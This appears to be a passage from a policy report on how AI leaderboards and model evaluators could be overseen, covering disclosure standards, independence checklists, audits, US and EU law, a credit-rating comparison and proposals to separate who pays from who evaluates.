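- Pieces Technologies told hospitals that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Texas's attorney general disputed the figure. In a 2024 settlement the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure it advertises.

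All three cases concern a vendor's claims about its own product. The IntelliVision case is the most relevant because the regulator checked the company's claim against a public ranking. A developer that advertised a rank earned by another model could face a similar complaint, although Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", which would help its defence.

Leaderboard operators are harder to hold liable than advertisers, because a ranking looks more like an opinion or a piece of journalism than an advertisement, and an honest mistake in one is rarely unlawful. An operator that sells evaluations is more exposed, because its claims to be neutral help it sell them. The FTC has also long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deceptive. Arena may change its published rules for the future, but breaking one while it still applied could cause it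 legal trouble.

### Shared formats for results

Reporting standards are meant to make omissions visible. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects scores from leaderboards, company reports and papers in a single format. The tool takes most of its data from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and database for test results, so operators don't have to fill in another form.

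The card specifies exactly which test each score comes from, instead of giving only a benchmark's name. For example, the 0.994 reported for GPT-5 on MATH is Artificial Analysis' figure for the advanced-maths part of a 500-problem version. The card also flags missing settings and conflicting scores from different sources, and shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

The tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations:

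| What the tool checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Scores missing at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Typical share of the documentation fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with a score from only one party | 98.2% |
| Cases with scores from several organisations where the gap passed the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic details and the developers none. These figures probably make operators look somewhat worse than they are, because a blank can also mean that nobody copied the information into the database. Artificial Analysis publishes its temperature settings, for instance, but they count only if somebody copies them over.

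Reuel and colleagues call the standard "permissive" because a card with many blanks still counts. This makes it easy to adopt but also easy to ignore, since the only penalty for leaving out information is a visible gap. The basic details, such as temperature and the prompt template, are settings for fixed benchmarks. A voting leaderboard would need other fields, including sampling rates, vote filters and the number of private variants behind each score.

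### Official guidance on running benchmarks

NIST's guidance is voluntary as well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It was still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) cited it. That network, which joins institutes from nine countries and the European Union, wrote its own guidance for third-party evaluators.

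The operator of a leaderboard with fixed tests could follow the NIST draft today, but the draft covers only automated benchmarks, so it is of little use to leaderboards based on people's votes. Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to add reliability as a goal alongside accuracy. For example, two models that each solve 80 of 100 tasks on every run would tie on most leaderboards, even if one always solves the same 80 and the other solves a different 80 each time. A business would usually prefer the more predictable model.

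The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible, including enough for others to repeat the evaluation where feasible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the exceptions are dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons, and details whose release would contaminate a test. The second exception could justify a leaderboard operator keeping its questions secret, but not hiding its customers or weighting.

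### The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum has written the most detailed rules on independence. According to its *Governance* page, the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says the standard requires, at a minimum, that evaluators can query the model without restriction, have enough computing power and time, and control their methods and how they present the results. Evaluators complete a checklist that also asks about conflicts of interest.

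In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, which both run leaderboards, signed in a personal capacity. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that embedded evaluators should not belong to leading AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

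The letter doesn't apply to leaderboards, but its conditions are a useful test for the companies that run them. Arena would fail the condition on other business because it sells evaluations to companies it ranks. Scale AI would struggle to meet the ownership condition because Meta holds 49% of it. Artificial Analysis has published too little about its income for readers to tell whether it would pass.

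In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 checklist has many gaps. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the evaluated company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so it misses people who have just left one or are about to join. In one assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit evaluator, a team member was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the answer on the form was still, correctly, "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which gave readers more information than the question required. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

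AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it has another gap that matters more for leaderboards. On Bak-Coleman's reading, it only requires disclosure when a competitor owns a stake in the evaluator. Scale AI could therefore rank OpenAI's models under AEF-1 as long as it disclosed Meta's stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about their medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a rival drug company may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

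*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), traced many of the forum's twelve members to the same donors and to former staff of AI companies. Part of the explanation, according to Kalkar and colleagues, is that few people are qualified and many of them have worked for developers. A four-year ban could therefore leave too few evaluators, while a four-year disclosure rule would add almost no burden and would also suit operators.

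### AVERI's audits

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). The Decoder reported that AVERI had $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four "assurance levels", from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models. AVERI has since tested a Google model, but no law requires anyone to buy such an audit.

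These audits cover developers' safety and security claims, not rankings. But an auditor with access to a developer's internal records could also check how many variants the developer tested privately and whether the released model was the one it had submitted, which leaderboard readers can't do. These checks would add little work to an audit, because most of the records would be in one place.

### Laws in the United States

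Kalkar and colleagues list the American laws and bills on independent verification up to October 2026. Illinois has the strongest law in force. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an annual audit of catastrophic risks by outside auditors who are financially independent of the developers.

California passed two laws in September. One lets evaluators apply for official status by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any developer to hire them. The other makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029. A leaderboard operator that sells private evaluations might conceivably count as an auditor, depending on how the state applies the definition, but one that only publishes a free ranking seems unlikely to.

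Connecticut is setting up a trial with up to five approved evaluators, and Virginia is studying the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce. All of these measures are aimed at developers or their auditors, so a leaderboard operator could publish a wrong ranking without violating any of them.

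### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

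Each company chooses its own auditor, and because the accord is voluntary, the main consequence of missing the deadline is embarrassment. Kalkar and colleagues think such self-regulation "risks cheapening" independent verification, because an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

The accord doesn't cover leaderboards, but it may affect them indirectly. All six companies have had models ranked on Arena, and their new auditors could check the companies' claims about those rankings if the companies or the government included benchmark claims in the audits' scope.

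### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act mentions access through APIs and further technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a draft of the detailed rules that adds model weights, hosting infrastructure and the same access that a provider gives its own employees. The European Commission has also consulted outsiders about who should do the evaluations, in a workshop described in its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

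These powers could apply to a developer that lied to the Commission about a benchmark, because the Act allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. They don't extend to a company that only ranks other companies' models. But benchmark results are among the factors the Commission can consider when it decides whether a model poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the developer. A flawed benchmark that nobody regulates could therefore influence how strictly the EU regulates a developer.

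| Measure | Who sets the rules | What must be disclosed | Who pays | Sanction | Reaches leaderboards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards (in use) | A research coalition | Test settings, source of the score | Project and contributors | Visible blanks | Yes, mainly fixed tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Methods and results, voluntarily | The evaluator | None | Yes, fixed tests only |
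| AEF-1 (in use) | Twelve evaluation groups | Access, methods, conflicts of interest | The evaluator | Criticism | Only if an operator adopts it |
| AVERI's audit levels (proposal) | AVERI and its co-authors | Audit findings | Not settled | Pressure from customers and insurers | No |
| Illinois audits (from 2028) | State law | Audit of catastrophic risks | The developer | Legal enforcement | No |
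| White House accord (auditors due 31 December) | Government and companies | Standards still to come | The developer | None in law | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | EU law and the Commission | Information and access on request | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Fines, market restrictions | No |

### The credit-rating comparison

Critics of developer-funded evaluation often point to credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top grades to securities built on risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

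In the US, credit rating agencies whose ratings have official standing must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which examines each of them every year. They have to publish their methods, significant errors and past accuracy, and keep sales staff out of rating decisions. An agency may not rate a client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. In the European Union, a single authority has supervised the agencies since 2011 and can fine them.

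Regulation of credit rating agencies has had mixed results. Investors can now see much more about how the agencies work. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017 to settle claims over ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis, though those cases relied on older laws against fraud and deception. Borrowers still choose and pay their agencies, and the three largest agencies still issue more than nine in ten ratings. Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign the agencies, but the SEC never adopted one.

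Applied literally, the 10% rule could force Arena to stop ranking the models readers care about most, if a few large developers supply most of its revenue. Requiring operators to name any customer that supplies more than 10% of their revenue would be more sensible.

Leaderboards differ from credit ratings in ways that weaken the comparison. A credit rating is usually a paid service, while leaderboard operators list many public models whether or not the developer is a customer. Before the crisis, financial rules also gave ratings legal force, for example by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated assets, whereas no one has to buy the top model on Arena. Developers can shop around to some extent by quoting the leaderboard that ranks their models most favorably, but they can't easily suppress the others.

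Leaderboards are harder to police than credit ratings in one respect. When a borrower defaults, people learn that its rating may have been wrong. No such event reveals that a model is ranked two places too high, so only someone with the leaderboard's data can find the mistake.

After the crisis, Congress also told regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. Governments could learn from that before they write leaderboard scores into procurement rules or AI laws, because an overseer matters less while a ranking is only advice.

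### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An independent administrator, rather than the companies, would choose the evaluator and pay it for completed stages of work, whatever the result. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify, inspect a sample of their work and penalise poor work. An evaluator whose work had serious faults would first have to redo the analysis at its own expense, then receive no new assignments for a time, and finally lose its official status.

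Kalkar and colleagues borrow much of their oversight model from accounting. In the US, listed companies pay fees that support a public board, which inspects their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a weaker model, the $130 million trust that Meta set up to fund its Oversight Board. The trust keeps Meta from paying board members directly, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

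Two other proposals differ on who would run the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new institution to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes asking the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety group, to launch a voluntary fund. That would start sooner, but the companies under assessment would be involved in the fund from the beginning.

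Esposito and Zhang offer an economic argument for public money that applies directly to leaderboards. An operator bears the cost of improving its test but captures only part of the benefit, because everyone who reads the scores gains. In their model the operator invests until

α × (public benefit of the next dollar) = cost of the next dollar

where α is the share of the benefit the operator can turn into income. If α is a quarter, the operator stops spending when another dollar would still bring the public four dollars of benefit. The model doesn't estimate α, so it supports some subsidy without saying how much. Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation already run on grants and donations, which suggests that donors partly accept the argument.

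None of the three funding schemes was designed for leaderboards, but a small version could work for them. Developers could pay a fixed fee to a fund that they don't control, and the fund could hire a reviewer to inspect each operator's logs, customer list and private tests. The operator would have to agree, or a law would have to require it. Without such a law, an operator could refuse and still publish, but buyers and journalists could reasonably be more suspicious of its ranking.

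### Cost, delay and small evaluators

Overseeing leaderboards should be much cheaper than safety audits. Re-testing five models every quarter would cost about $16,000 a year at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's median of about $800 per agent, though the newest models cost more. Checking a voting leaderboard requires access to its records but no new tests. Most of the expense would be the reviewers' salaries.

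Delay is a stronger objection to oversight. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading lab's model releases. If a reviewer took six weeks to approve each score, a model would have only a couple of weeks on the leaderboard before the lab released the next one. An overseer can avoid this by reviewing an operator's methods once or twice a year and checking a random sample of scores after publication, much as inspectors do with company accounts. Some wrong scores would stay up until the next inspection, but wrong scores already stay up today.

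Capture is the hardest problem to prevent by design. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than the public. Two measures on Kalkar and colleagues' list give some reason for concern. Companies that pass Connecticut's checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, and one draft federal bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. An "approved" badge on a leaderboard could likewise protect an operator even if its ranking was wrong.

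Kalkar and colleagues propose separate bodies to write the rules, apply them, and inspect those who apply them. This makes capture harder, because a company would have to influence several bodies instead of one. But it doesn't create more experts, and the same few people could end up staffing every body.

Rules can also favour large organisations that can afford compliance staff. Kalkar and colleagues would let a small evaluator meet the quality requirements with written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations. That seems enough for a university group that runs one benchmark.

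Dependence on other people's resources may be a bigger barrier than paperwork. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests had at most partial independence if somebody else controlled the computing power, funding or model access. They saw a similar pattern in joint tests by government institutes. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running the models. The institutes leading the tests did that.

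A small leaderboard that relies on free credits from the developers it ranks would still depend on them if it were certified. Guaranteed access to the models on published terms would help it more, because a developer could no longer punish a bad score by cutting off its access.
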